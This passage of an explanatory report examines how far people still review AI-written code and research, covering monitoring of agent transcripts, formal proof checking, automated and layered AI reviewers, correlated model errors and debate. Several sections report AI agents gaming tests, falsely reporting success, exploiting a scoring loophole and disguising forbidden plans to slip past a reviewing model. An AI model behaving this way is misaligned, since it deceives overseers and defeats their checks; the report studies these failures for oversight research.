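Much of this decline comes from changes getting larger. The study's monthly figures imply that the average reviewed change without detected AI grew from about 370 lines to about 600, while comments per reviewed change fell by only about a fifth, from about 1.45 to 1.13. Changes with detected AI were longer still, at around 760 lines, and received about 1.2 comments each. Some of the added lines probably needed no comment, since the count includes automatically generated files. But if larger changes need more comments, reviewers' attention has fallen by more than the drop in comments per change suggests.

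Review was weakest for 42 accounts that each merged 300 or more pull requests in at least one quarter. Bodkin and colleagues call them "fleet operators" because they appear to use automation to submit changes in bulk. These accounts' share of merged changes rose from about 5% in early 2024 to 15% in the second quarter of 2026. People reviewed about half of their changes in early 2024 but only 20% in June 2026. The June rate was 44% in repositories that were active throughout the study, so much of the fall came from newer or less active projects. The researchers did not check whether AI had written the fleet operators' changes, many of which may be routine updates.

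Elsewhere in open source, review seems to be thinner. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests made jointly by people and AI closed without an explicit review. It also found that when contributors who didn't own the code used AI, their changes were approved faster and with less scrutiny than those of core members. For purely human work the pattern was reversed, as one would expect, since newcomers know the code less well. The prominent AI projects in the study by Bodkin and colleagues may have stricter review habits than the average project.

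### What comment counts cannot show

Counting comments is an unreliable way to measure reviewers' attention. A reviewer can read 600 lines closely, find nothing wrong and approve them without comment, while another can correct three variable names without understanding what the program does. He and colleagues call a review "substantive" if it includes a written comment, which is sensible for a large dataset but has the same weakness.

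Fewer comments could also mean better code. An AI reviewer may have caught small errors before a person looked, or the author and reviewer may have settled the difficult points in a call. Even for accounts outside the fleet group, only 20–26% of merged changes in the open-source AI projects had any human comment attached to a line of code.

A comment from a person's account doesn't prove that the person wrote it. Of the developers surveyed in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% had used AI to understand a pull request or guide their review. Between 39% and 46%, depending on the kind of use, had AI help them produce review comments, and 13–23% had let it produce comments on its own. A comment count may therefore overstate how much attention people gave a change. It can also understate it, because a reviewer who asks an AI to explain an unfamiliar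 function may understand the change better than earlier reviewers did and still not comment.

Comments and participation are still worth tracking. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 2013 study in which reviewers said their main difficulty was understanding the change, and a 2014 study in which participation in review predicted how many defects appeared after release. Both predate coding agents, so the relationship between participation and defects may have changed. Bodkin and colleagues treat a fall in comments as a reason to investigate, and warn that steady numbers don't prove that anyone understands the code. Neither their study nor He and colleagues' planted errors to see how many the reviewers would catch, so their measures of review activity don't show how much reviewers noticed.

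### How many transcripts people read

Anthropic and OpenAI have published more about monitoring their agents than about reviewing their code. At Anthropic, AI monitors read transcripts of agents' work and flag those that might contain harmful behaviour. Other automated steps then filter and summarise the flagged transcripts, and people read a few of them. Pistillo and colleagues collected the numbers from two Anthropic publications.

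| Stage at Anthropic | Transcripts per week |
|---|---|
| All transcripts (implied) | 50–100 million |
| AI monitors flag | About 100,000 |
| People read | About 50 |

Anthropic says its monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand, so 100,000 flags imply a total of 50 million to 100 million transcripts. People read about one in 2,000 of the flagged transcripts, or one in every one to two million overall, which is at most 0.0001%.

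Pistillo and colleagues calculate from a March 2026 OpenAI post that between 0.001% and 0.01% of transcripts from the company's internal coding agents (one to ten in every 100,000) went on to further review. This figure is not directly comparable with Anthropic's, which is much lower. OpenAI's covers coding agents and counts transcripts that its system escalated, while Anthropic's counts those that people read. The companies may also divide an agent's work into transcripts differently.

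These percentages measure safety monitoring, not how much code people read. An engineer can study every line of a pull request without opening the transcript of the agent that wrote it, and someone who reads a transcript for signs of sabotage may never check whether the experiment was sound. Pistillo and colleagues write in their summary that human personnel review less than 0.01% of internal agent activity, but this doesn't mean that more than 99.99% of the companies' code goes unread.

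A low rate of human reading isn't necessarily a failure of monitoring either. Most transcripts presumably record an agent doing what it was told, and no company could have people read them all. At five minutes each, even 50 million transcripts a week would need more than 100,000 full-time readers. Reading all 100,000 flagged transcripts would need about 210. A wealthy company could hire a team that large, so the small number of flagged transcripts that people read partly reflects a choice about how far to trust the filters.

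Reading 50 transcripts also gives limited information about the rest. If Anthropic picked them at random from the flagged ones and reviewers found nothing harmful, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 6% of flagged transcripts were harmful, which could still mean almost 6,000 a week. The selection isn't random, though, because automated filters choose what people see. Reviewers are more likely to see serious cases if the filters work well, but they will never find a kind of misbehaviour that the filters consistently overlook.

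### Who reads the code at the labs

There is little public information about human code review at the leading companies. Bodkin and colleagues found no leading lab that publishes metrics on whether its staff understand what agents produce.

At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer reads every proposed change before it can merge. The company doesn't say what share of changes a person also reads. It has complained that human review has become a bottleneck, which suggests that people still reviewed enough code in the first half of 2026 for a queue to form. But a company can clear such a queue by reviewing less, as the company in He and colleagues' study did.

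An account by Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, suggests that Anthropic is moving in that direction. In July 2026 he published "Steps of AI Adoption", a scale of how organisations use agents, and placed Anthropic on step 3 and "pushing toward 4". As Bodkin and colleagues describe the scale, people at step 3 manage by exception, stepping in when something seems wrong, with automatic reviews and controls on what the agents receive as safeguards. At step 4, Claude starts most of the agents itself, and people state what they want and also watch for exceptions. Bodkin and colleagues point out that neither step includes a check on whether anyone understands the result. Managing by exception also requires some sign that there is a problem, but the faulty data filter produced a better score and no error message.

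OpenAI publishes how often its researchers intervene in agents' tasks, which is its closest published measure of human attention. Bodkin and colleagues object that an intervention doesn't show whether the researcher understood the code. Telling an agent to try again after seeing an error message counts as an intervention, just as reading a script and spotting a flawed comparison does.

Google says the most about human approval. It reports that its engineers approve the code that AI generates, but it doesn't say how closely they read it. About half of all pull requests at the company He and colleagues studied received an approval without any comment, so a company could truthfully report that people approved most of its code even if reviewers made no comment on much of it.

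Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in a personal statement on AI risk that "I myself barely look at raw code anymore", as quoted by Bodkin and colleagues. He also said that human researchers were losing the ability and the will to take real ownership of model-driven research. A colleague who posts under the name "roon" said that staff had "really no choice" but to have one copy of the company's Astra model read what another had produced. According to roon, people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier.

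Anthropic acknowledged a similar risk in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a safety report published in February 2026. Pistillo and colleagues quote it as saying that "teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand" and may rely on the model for tasks that affect the integrity of its own evaluations. It is unclear from this wording whether Anthropic had seen this happen or was only warning that it could. One employee quoted in *When AI builds itself* was more definite, describing days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I’ve been up to anymore".

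Statements from a few people don't establish how common the habit is, even within one team, and people with striking experiences are more likely to post about them. But Selsam, roon and Cherny all know the work first-hand, and their accounts fit the pressure that Amdahl's law predicts. They also fit the shift toward automated review that He and colleagues measured at a company with far less capable agents than the labs now use.

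Someone who doesn't read the code can still check what it produces, as with the fresh exam in the filter example. But Selsam also says that researchers increasingly rely on the models "even to perceive the world", and a lead who relies on an agent to run the fresh exam and report the score has not checked the result independently.

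## Which results can be checked without following how they were made?

A research lead who hasn't read an agent's code can still tell whether the result is right if checking it is easier than producing it. For example, finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. The check is the same whether the answer came from a mathematician, an AI agent or a guess.

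AI companies' work varies widely in how well its results can be checked without following how they were made. The table below lists the checks roughly from most to least conclusive, except for the proof, which a computer can check completely.

| Work | A check that ignores how it was made | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A faster program that should give the same output | Time both programs and compare their outputs | Inputs that nobody tried |
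| A proof in a formal language | Run a proof checker | A theorem that differs from the intended one |
| A higher benchmark score | Test the model again with new questions | Faults that the benchmark doesn't cover |
| A safety assessment of a new model | Repeat some of the experiments | Whether the experiments together justify the conclusion |
| A choice of research direction | Wait for the results | What the rejected directions would have produced |

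This kind of check works well for speeding up a program, which is partly why Anthropic can let Claude rewrite training code and measure the result. The tester still has to decide how much the new output may differ from the old, because computers round numbers, and adding them in a different order can change the last digits. If the tester allows too large a difference, a program could run faster by skipping part of the calculation and still pass.

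### What a proof checker establishes

Ordinary mathematical proofs leave out steps that a trained reader can fill in, but a formal proof includes every step, so a computer can check it down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes Lean, the software mathematicians use most for this, and its shared library, Mathlib, which contains nearly 300,000 theorems. People used to write formal proofs themselves. One for the Kepler conjecture, about packing spheres, took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its AI had written in 11 days.

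On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all the zeros of the zeta function, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. The zeta function encodes the prime numbers. According to *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier 2026), Alpöge posted a four-page note but no paper. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean. At ten seconds a line, one person would need more than twenty years of full-time work to read it.

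The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof a day later. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four grounds for this:

1. The statement is correct. Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had examined carefully.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof.
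3. The code proves that statement and no other. Two independent tools compared Alpöge's theorem with Mathlib's version and found them identical.
4. The proof is valid. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted every step.

Lean checks every proof with a small program called the kernel, so nobody needs to trust the much larger software around it or the AI that wrote the proof. But the kernel can have bugs. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls a spike in these bugs in 2026, when AI models became very good at finding them, and a worry that an agent might exploit one to avoid writing a real proof. Breitner has not seen an agent try this unless someone asked it to. He nevertheless built a checker, con-leche, that comes with a formal proof that it can never accept a false statement, assuming that standard set theory is sound. Con-leche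 was one of the checkers that accepted Alpöge's proof.

Lean also lets an author assume a statement without proof by declaring it an axiom, and an author could in principle do this with the hard part of a proof. To check for this, Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, listed the axioms behind the main theorems and found only Lean's three standard ones. He also compiled all 175,187 files and had a second, independently written kernel check the roughly 1.5 million declarations that the theorems depend on.

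On 25 November, Luke Sernau, colleagues at Anthropic, and Claude posted a version of the proof with about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. It proves the same statements, word for word. Rubinstein ran it through six kernels in five hours, and all six accepted it. He didn't have to work out which parts of the original the new version had cut or rewritten.

### What people still have to read

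No proof checker can detect whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the blog of a mathematician who works with Lean, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right at a glance. It says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. In Lean the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

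Someone would notice that mistake as soon as they tried to prove the statement. A statement that is accidentally too weak is more dangerous. If its conditions contradict each other, no number meets them, so the theorem is trivially true and Lean will correctly accept a very short proof.

For the Riemann hypothesis, people have little to read. Mathlib's statement is roughly that if s is a zero of the zeta function, and is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of s is 1/2. A reader also has to check Mathlib's definition of the zeta function or trust the experts who did. Alpöge's release includes a more general result about related functions, Dirichlet L-functions, and the statements of that result come from the release, not Mathlib. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through them clause by clause and finds that two of them must use "less than" rather than "less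 than or equal to". With "less than or equal to", they would be false because they would cover zeros whose real part is not 1/2.

Other theorems need far more reading. The Xena post describes a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, that relies on over 10,000 lines of definitions missing from Mathlib. It also discusses the company Axiom's formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. The blog's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all of these definitions carefully. The best evidence that they are right is that Axiom's system proved the theorem, since a wrong definition would probably have made it false.

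People can also mistake what a proof covers. Of 290 theorems that OpenAI published with Lean code in October, the code for about 38 did not state the paper's main result, according to the Xena post. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed so.

The Riemann proof has been certified, so mathematicians can already rely on the theorem, but they can't yet follow the whole argument in ordinary mathematical language. A research lead with one unexplained filter is in the same position on a much smaller scale. With help from Claude and two other AI tools, Rubinstein is writing a guide to the proof in the style of classical number theory. The draft of 22 November runs to 265 pages and still rests on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove.

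### Why most research code has no specification

Engineers can prove things about programs too, if they can write a specification, which is an exact statement of what the program must do. For a program that sorts a list, the specification only needs to require that the output be in order and contain the same items as the input.

Nobody can write such a specification for the data filter in the earlier example. The filter should keep the web pages that make a model better, and "better" has no formal definition. Which pages help is also an empirical question that researchers answer by training models. Even if an engineer proved that the filter scores each page exactly as its code prescribes, the filter would still let the exam answers in.

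Some research code has exact requirements. A program that splits a calculation among thousands of chips should return the same result as a single chip would, apart from rounding. But many scripts serve only one experiment, and a full specification could take longer to write than the script. Someone would then have to check the specification, as mathematicians have to check the statement of a theorem.

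### When agents satisfy the test and skip the task

Without a specification, companies rely on tests and scores, which cover only some of what they want. An agent that must make a failing test pass can fix the bug, or it can make the program return the expected answer whenever it receives the test's input. The second approach is an example of reward hacking, which means satisfying the test or score used to measure a task without doing the task.

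Anthropic and OpenAI have tested their own models on coding tasks that are impossible to complete. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites their findings that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default and that GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Neither model is the newest, and agents are more likely to cheat on impossible tasks than on ordinary ones, so these rates are a poor guide to how often cheating happens in daily work. They do show that a passed test is weak evidence of correct work when an agent has had trouble passing it honestly.

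Agents can game the scoring even in mathematics. Frontier's *AI Is Starting to Build Its Successor. Who Gets to Say Wait?* (2026) describes an experiment in which Google DeepMind researchers put a hundred AI agents into a simulated mathematics conference. One agent found a way to get credit for proofs that proved nothing. Some agents copied the trick, others reported it, and one sent the organisers a technical report with a fix. The contest collapsed about half an hour after the discovery, and people read the complaints only afterwards. The organisers could let this happen because the system was isolated.

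The people who checked the Riemann proof made such a trick much harder. They took the statement from a library that Alpöge and Claude had not written, and they ran the checkers on an exported copy that malicious code in the original files could not affect. A company that lets its agents edit the tests or run the only copy of them lacks these protections.

### Ten alignment failures with a score

Alignment research tries to make models behave as their developers intend. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested whether AI agents could do some of this research. They chose ten failures that researchers already knew how to measure, including deception, reward hacking and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train it out of a small open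 model. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour and received a score, then tried again for up to 48 hours.

The score came from three to five benchmarks for each failure. On each benchmark, the researchers calculated how much of the possible improvement a method had achieved:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

A model that rose from 60% to 80% would have closed half the gap to 100%. The researchers combined the results with a geometric mean, which multiplies n results and takes the nth root. A method that closed 80% of the gap on one benchmark and none on another would therefore score zero, so an agent couldn't succeed by improving on the easiest benchmark alone. The agents never saw the test questions, and the researchers disqualified methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general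 knowledge or following instructions.

The researchers also tested the agents' methods on a benchmark that the agents did not know about, to find out whether the improvement was real. The agents' top method beat the untrained model on this benchmark for all ten failures. The chosen methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times the size, and nearly always reduced the bad behaviour in open-ended conversations with Petri, an automated auditing tool.

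The researchers then compared the agents with 28 people who had published on at least one of the ten failures. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and together they covered seven of the failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. But the people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts, and the highest of many noisy scores is usually partly luck. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison, and conclude that agents can supply many promising methods for people to refine.

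An automated monitor found that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent reran the same method, hoping to score higher by chance. One described this as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Others built training data that imitated a benchmark, or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past a reviewing model. None of the cheating attempts became a reported result, and only one reached the top three on its leaderboard. However, the model that confirmed each case was also Claude Opus 4.8, so the count would leave out any trick that this model doesn't recognise as cheating.

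The study was possible because its results could be measured. Agents could try hundreds of ideas without a person judging each one, and the researchers could check whether improvements carried over to new tests. They did not when agents had worked on only one benchmark. Chen and colleagues add that such work is comparatively safe to automate, because each fix is judged by its results on benchmarks chosen in advance, so a reviewer cannot approve a bad one by mistake. People still had to pick the failures and make sure that the benchmarks measured them.

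A further test was closer to what AI companies might do with their own models. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on a Petri audit of all ten failures. The released Opus 4.8, which had been through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. Sonnet 5 was working to raise the audit score itself, whereas in the main experiments the audit was an independent test. The 65% is therefore weaker evidence that the model would behave well elsewhere.

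### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

In these examples, agents are best suited to the kind of work Leike called "crisp" in November 2024 on the blog *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. Bowkis and colleagues at AISI build on his distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks. A crisp task has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on whether an answer is right. A fuzzy task lacks such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree. Most tasks fall somewhere between the two.

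Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge. Almost anyone can tell whether a picture contains a bus, though few could write down an exact rule for doing so. Bowkis and colleagues focus on fuzzy tasks where human judgement is "systematically flawed", such as deciding what an experiment implies about a model's behaviour in untested situations. If people train agents by approving work of this kind, the agents learn to produce whatever people approve, including work that people approve by mistake.

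An overall safety assessment estimates how likely it is that a new model is secretly pursuing aims of its own. Researchers have to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, because they can't give the model a chance to cause serious harm and watch what it does. They then have to judge how much evidence each result provides about the new model's aims.

Developers also have to combine the results. Suppose ten papers each suggest that a model is safe, and each has a one in ten chance of being misleading. If the papers are independent, the chance that all ten are misleading is one in ten billion. But if all ten rely on the same assumption, which has a one in ten chance of being false, the chance is about one in ten. An assessment that treated these papers as independent would then be far too confident, even if the research behind each one was careful and honest.

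Human researchers make such errors too. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents' errors to be harder to find, partly because training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves those they don't. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might save a test of whether a model is scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model. Reviewers would also be under pressure to hurry because agents produce so much research.

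In most fields, later work exposes earlier mistakes. A company that overestimates its new model's capabilities will find out when people use it, but if it overestimates the model's safety, it may find out only after the model has done serious harm. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for colleagues on AISI's alignment team, calls tasks "unsafe to verify" when mistakes in them may come to light only through such harm.

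### Do the successes answer the argument?

The Riemann proof and the ten alignment failures don't contradict Bowkis and colleagues, because people had already made both tasks crisp. Mathematicians had written and vetted the statement of the hypothesis, and safety researchers had built the benchmarks. But the successes show how much a company can gain by turning a fuzzy task into a crisp one. Once researchers had several different tests for deception, which seems hard to define, agents could work on it for two days without anyone judging each attempt.

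Someone still has to decide whether the tests measure what matters. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmarks only approximate how a model behaves in real use, and that they did not check whether the improvements last through extended training on other tasks. Agents also have no test to work against when a failure is so new or rare that nobody has built one.

There is reason to be more optimistic than Bowkis and colleagues. Their claim that agents' errors will be harder to catch than human ones is largely a prediction, and they accept that many current errors are relatively easy to catch. Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, points out that a lot of alignment research consists of ordinary experiments, which people have a good record of evaluating. A company could check that part of the work by having a second team repeat the important experiments,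 without following everything the agents did the first time.

But experiments that seem clear-cut can depend on judgement calls. An agent that searches for bad behaviour in a model has to choose which behaviours to look for, what situations to create and how to interpret the responses. In the filter example, the exam score was exact, but whether the exam was a fair test was a matter of judgement.

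Bowkis and colleagues propose an experiment to test their prediction. One team would have an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers, and another would search for them with agents' help. The results would show which kinds of error reviewers miss and how serious those errors are.

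## Can AI models review each other's work?

When a company's staff can't read everything its agents produce, they can have other models review it. By April 2026, the software company that He and colleagues studied was using models to review most of its pull requests. How far such review can replace people depends on how many faults the reviewing model finds, and whether those include the ones the working model missed.

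### How automated review works

In a typical setup, opening a pull request starts a second model, which reads the proposed changes and the surrounding code and writes comments, for example that a loop skips the last item in a list. The model or person that wrote the code then fixes the problem or explains why there isn't one. At Anthropic, Claude checks changes for bugs, security flaws and other defects. Claude also writes most of the changes there, so two copies of it may resolve every comment before an engineer looks at the code.

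Some automated reviewers, including one in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, approve or refuse an agent's actions instead of reviewing its code. In an internal evaluation, GPT-6 Astra never tried to bypass this reviewer's refusals, even when OpenAI had deliberately left a way to do so and Astra could not finish the task otherwise. AI monitors can still miss things, and OpenAI found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's.

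Companies also arrange reviewers in layers, so that people read only what several models have passed on. At Anthropic, about 50 transcripts a week reach a person this way. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a test of how well models plan experiments, used a smaller version. One agent proposed experiments and another, the coder, ran them. A monitor read every proposal before it reached the coder, to enforce the rules of the task. A second monitor read every report the coder sent back, because the coder could see the test data and might reveal something about it. After each run, an auditor based on Claude Opus 5.5 read the transcripts and logs and flagged results that the agents seemed to have obtained by breaking the rules. People then checked each flag and discarded the results where the agents had broken the rules.

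This auditor could catch faults much like the one in the data-filter example. In a third of the submissions that broke the rules, the agents had trained a model on data that the task reserved for scoring. The auditor flagged none of the final submissions from the leading models, including those from Opus 5.5 itself. Jaffe and Sherburn attribute this partly to careful prompts and task design. Checking the flags by hand removes false alarms, but it can't reveal violations the auditor missed.

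### What a third of the bugs means

Anthropic studied past incidents on claude.ai, its chat website, and found that its automated Claude reviewer, if run on every code change, would have caught roughly a third of the responsible bugs before they reached the live product.

These bugs had already got past the engineers and whatever checks Anthropic used when it merged the code. Claude would have caught a third of them and missed the rest. Catching a third is still a substantial gain over the existing checks, since Anthropic considers those engineers among the best in the world at building such systems.

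The figure covers only bugs that engineers missed and that later caused an incident, so it isn't a catch rate for bugs in general. Claude might have easily found the bugs that engineers caught themselves. Research code may also have many bugs that never cause an incident, because a faulty experiment often produces a believable number instead of a crash. Anthropic gives no figure for false alarms either, and engineers will soon stop reading a reviewer's warnings if it raises twenty for every real bug.

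A model that catches a smaller share of the defects in each change than a human reviewer can still find more in total if it reads every change. Suppose an engineer has time to read only a third of the changes and finds 70% of the defects in those. She finds about 23% of all defects. A model that reads every change but finds only a third of the defects in each one finds 33%. It also returns its comments within minutes and reads the last change of the day as closely as the first.

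### When reviewers share a blind spot

Two reviewers should catch more defects than one, but how many more depends on whether they miss the same ones. Suppose a codebase contains 1,000 defects and each reviewer misses 30% of them. If their errors are independent, the second misses 30% of the 300 that the first missed, so 90 get through.

Errors are correlated when the reviewers tend to fail on the same cases. If each reviewer misses a share p of the defects, and the correlation between their misses is ρ, the share that both miss is:

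p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

With p = 0.3 and ρ = 0.5, this comes to 0.09 + 0.105 = 0.195, so 195 defects get through, more than twice as many as before. With ρ = 1, the second reviewer catches none of the 300 defects the first one missed.

A company may therefore do better with a weaker reviewer that makes different mistakes. If the second reviewer missed half of all defects, but independently of the first, only 150 would get past both.

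Adding more copies of the same model may hardly help. Two reviewers' errors could have a correlation of 0.5 because neither can recognise about 176 of 1,000 defects, while each misses 15% of the other 824 at random. A third reviewer that also couldn't recognise those 176 would reduce the number of defects missed by all reviewers from 195 to about 179, and further copies could not reduce it below 176. If the reviewers' errors were independent, a third reviewer would reduce the number from 90 to 27.

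Correlation may also help explain Anthropic's result. In the example with ρ = 0.5, the second reviewer finds 70% of all defects but only 105 of the 300 that the first one missed, or 35%. Anthropic's figure would fit equally well with a strong reviewer that tends to miss the same bugs as the company's engineers or a weak one that finds a third of all bugs.

Models share many of their mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, models choosing at random among the three wrong answers would agree only a third of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different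 companies had built them.

*Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve. It also found that models judging answers gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. Earlier research had shown that models favour their own output, and this result suggests that they also favour the output of similar models. A copy of Claude reviewing Claude's code could make similar mistakes and also judge the code too favourably.

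These studies used models that companies have since replaced, and answering exam questions is different from reviewing code. Current models do sometimes disagree. In *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (2026), GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 judged whether each answer from two small models refused a request or warned of danger. They agreed on 77% of the answers, although the researchers had predicted at least 85% for every pair of judges. If such a question has a right answer, one judge must be wrong whenever the two disagree, so their error rates here add up to at least 23%. A company could usefully have a person review the disagreements, but that would not catch mistakes that both judges make.

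A model trained on another model's grades can learn to exploit the grader's mistakes, just as a model trained on human approval can. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports one user's impression that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the person asking wanted.

Companies can try to make the reviewer's mistakes less like the author's. They can use a model from another developer, though they may not want to show a competitor's model their research code. They can also give the reviewer different evidence. In the filter example, a second model reading the same code would probably approve it, while one told to search the training text for exam questions would probably find the leak. Formal verification goes furthest, since a proof checker doesn't make the kinds of mistakes a language model does.

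### Critique and debate

Scalable oversight methods are meant to let people supervise work they could not judge unaided. Many assume that a person can check a specific objection more easily than the whole piece of work.

In critique, one model does the work and another looks for flaws and identifies exactly where they are. For example, a model reviewing the data filter might flag a web page in the training text that contains question 7 of the engineering exam and its answer. The research lead can open that page and confirm the problem in a minute, without understanding how the filter scores pages.

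In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, OpenAI researchers McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-4 to criticise code that a model had written. The critic found more bugs than people OpenAI paid to review the code, but it also reported more bugs that didn't exist. People who worked with the critic found about as many real bugs as it did alone and reported fewer false ones.

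Debate adds an opponent. It usually works like this:

1. Two models receive the same question and defend different answers.
2. Each makes its case, then attacks the other's, for a fixed number of rounds.
3. A judge who knows less than the debaters reads the exchange and picks a winner.
4. If developers are using debate for training, they reward the winning model.

Debate between models relies on the hope that a false claim is harder to defend than to expose. If so, honest arguments will tend to win, and training on debates will make models more honest. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment in which models debated questions about a text that the judge could not read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. Model judges' accuracy rose from 48% to 76%.

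The questions in that experiment were well suited to debate, because each had a right answer and the debaters could quote the text to support their claims. If the debate is about whether ten experiments together show that a model is safe, there may be no single quotation that settles it. A debate also can't expose a flaw that both models overlook, so correlated errors are a problem here too.

Debate also does not solve the problem of volume. A human judge needs time to read each exchange, and a company with thousands of changes a day has few people to spare. It can use a model as the judge, but that model may share the debaters' blind spots. Bodkin and colleagues expect the quantity of AI output to overwhelm human oversight well before its difficulty does, and they know of no research on scaling human oversight to such volumes.

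They also found no documented case of a frontier lab using scalable oversight protocols in production. Anthropic's code reviewer resembles a simple form of critique, since it points out flaws for someone to fix. But scalable oversight protocols are meant to give a person a reliable basis for judging the work, and a comment that one AI writes and another resolves doesn't provide that.

### Choosing between research proposals

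Research reviewers also have to judge whether an idea is worth pursuing. In the filter example, the research lead would do this before the agent used any computing time. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can make this judgment for AI safety research.

One benchmark tests whether a model can pick which of two proposals a human researcher preferred. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions, one of which asked how to anticipate attacks that nobody has designed tests for. Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four people on each question. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart and with strong confidence.

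Guessing would score 50%. The best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60%, and the other frontier models did no better than chance. Baig and colleagues estimate that experienced researchers would score 77%, a figure they couldn't measure directly because many of the pairs had no second researcher who had scored both proposals. On the 50 pairs that did, the two researchers agreed 83% of the time.

Part of the gap arises because models often dwelt on how well a proposal answered its question, although the scoring guide told both them and the human researchers not to. Baig and colleagues report that Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Since it scored 60% overall, it must have chosen correctly in only about four of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. Hiding the question raised models' scores on those 18 pairs by 17 percentage points.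 A panel of models will also have this bias if its members share it.

Models also changed their estimates by up to 25 percentage points when they saw the same two proposals in the opposite order. The order should make no difference, and consistency is supposed to be an advantage of AI review. A company can at least ask a model twice, once in each order, and average the answers, as Baig and colleagues did. Even then, the models most sensitive to the order tended to score worse.

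The human scores also need caution. Before discussion, researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time, barely more than chance. Agreement rose to 68% after discussion, but only among judgements researchers held with strong confidence, and the two-point-gap rule raised it further. The benchmark therefore contains the clearest cases, and people would presumably do much worse on ordinary pairs. The researchers had also talked to a colleague, while each model judged alone. In 17% of the disagreements, one of the two researchers had misread the proposal, which a model might do less often.

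Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance on this test, although they were among the leading models on general tests of agents. Each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points, so small differences between models mean little. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap with people.

### Planning experiments and reading the results

Models look much stronger in TasteVal, which measures how well they choose experiments for a given problem. The model under test describes an experiment, the coder runs it on a single chip, and the model uses the results to plan the next one. This repeats until the model has used 40 hours of chip time. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight tasks, including ones on choosing training data and making models resist hostile prompts. They recruited 24 experts, who worked with the same coder and could not use AI to design experiments or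 interpret results.

A model's compute multiplier on a task is how much computing the best expert attempt needs to reach a given score, divided by how much the model needs to reach the same score. If the expert attempt needs 20 hours of computing and the model needs 10, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Each of its attempts cost about $280, compared with about $9,100 for an expert's. The best models' multiplier has doubled roughly every three months since December 2025, while the quality of their final results has a doubling time of about fifteen months.

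| | TASTE | TasteVal |
|---|---|---|
| What the model does | Picks the better of two written proposals | Plans experiments one after another |
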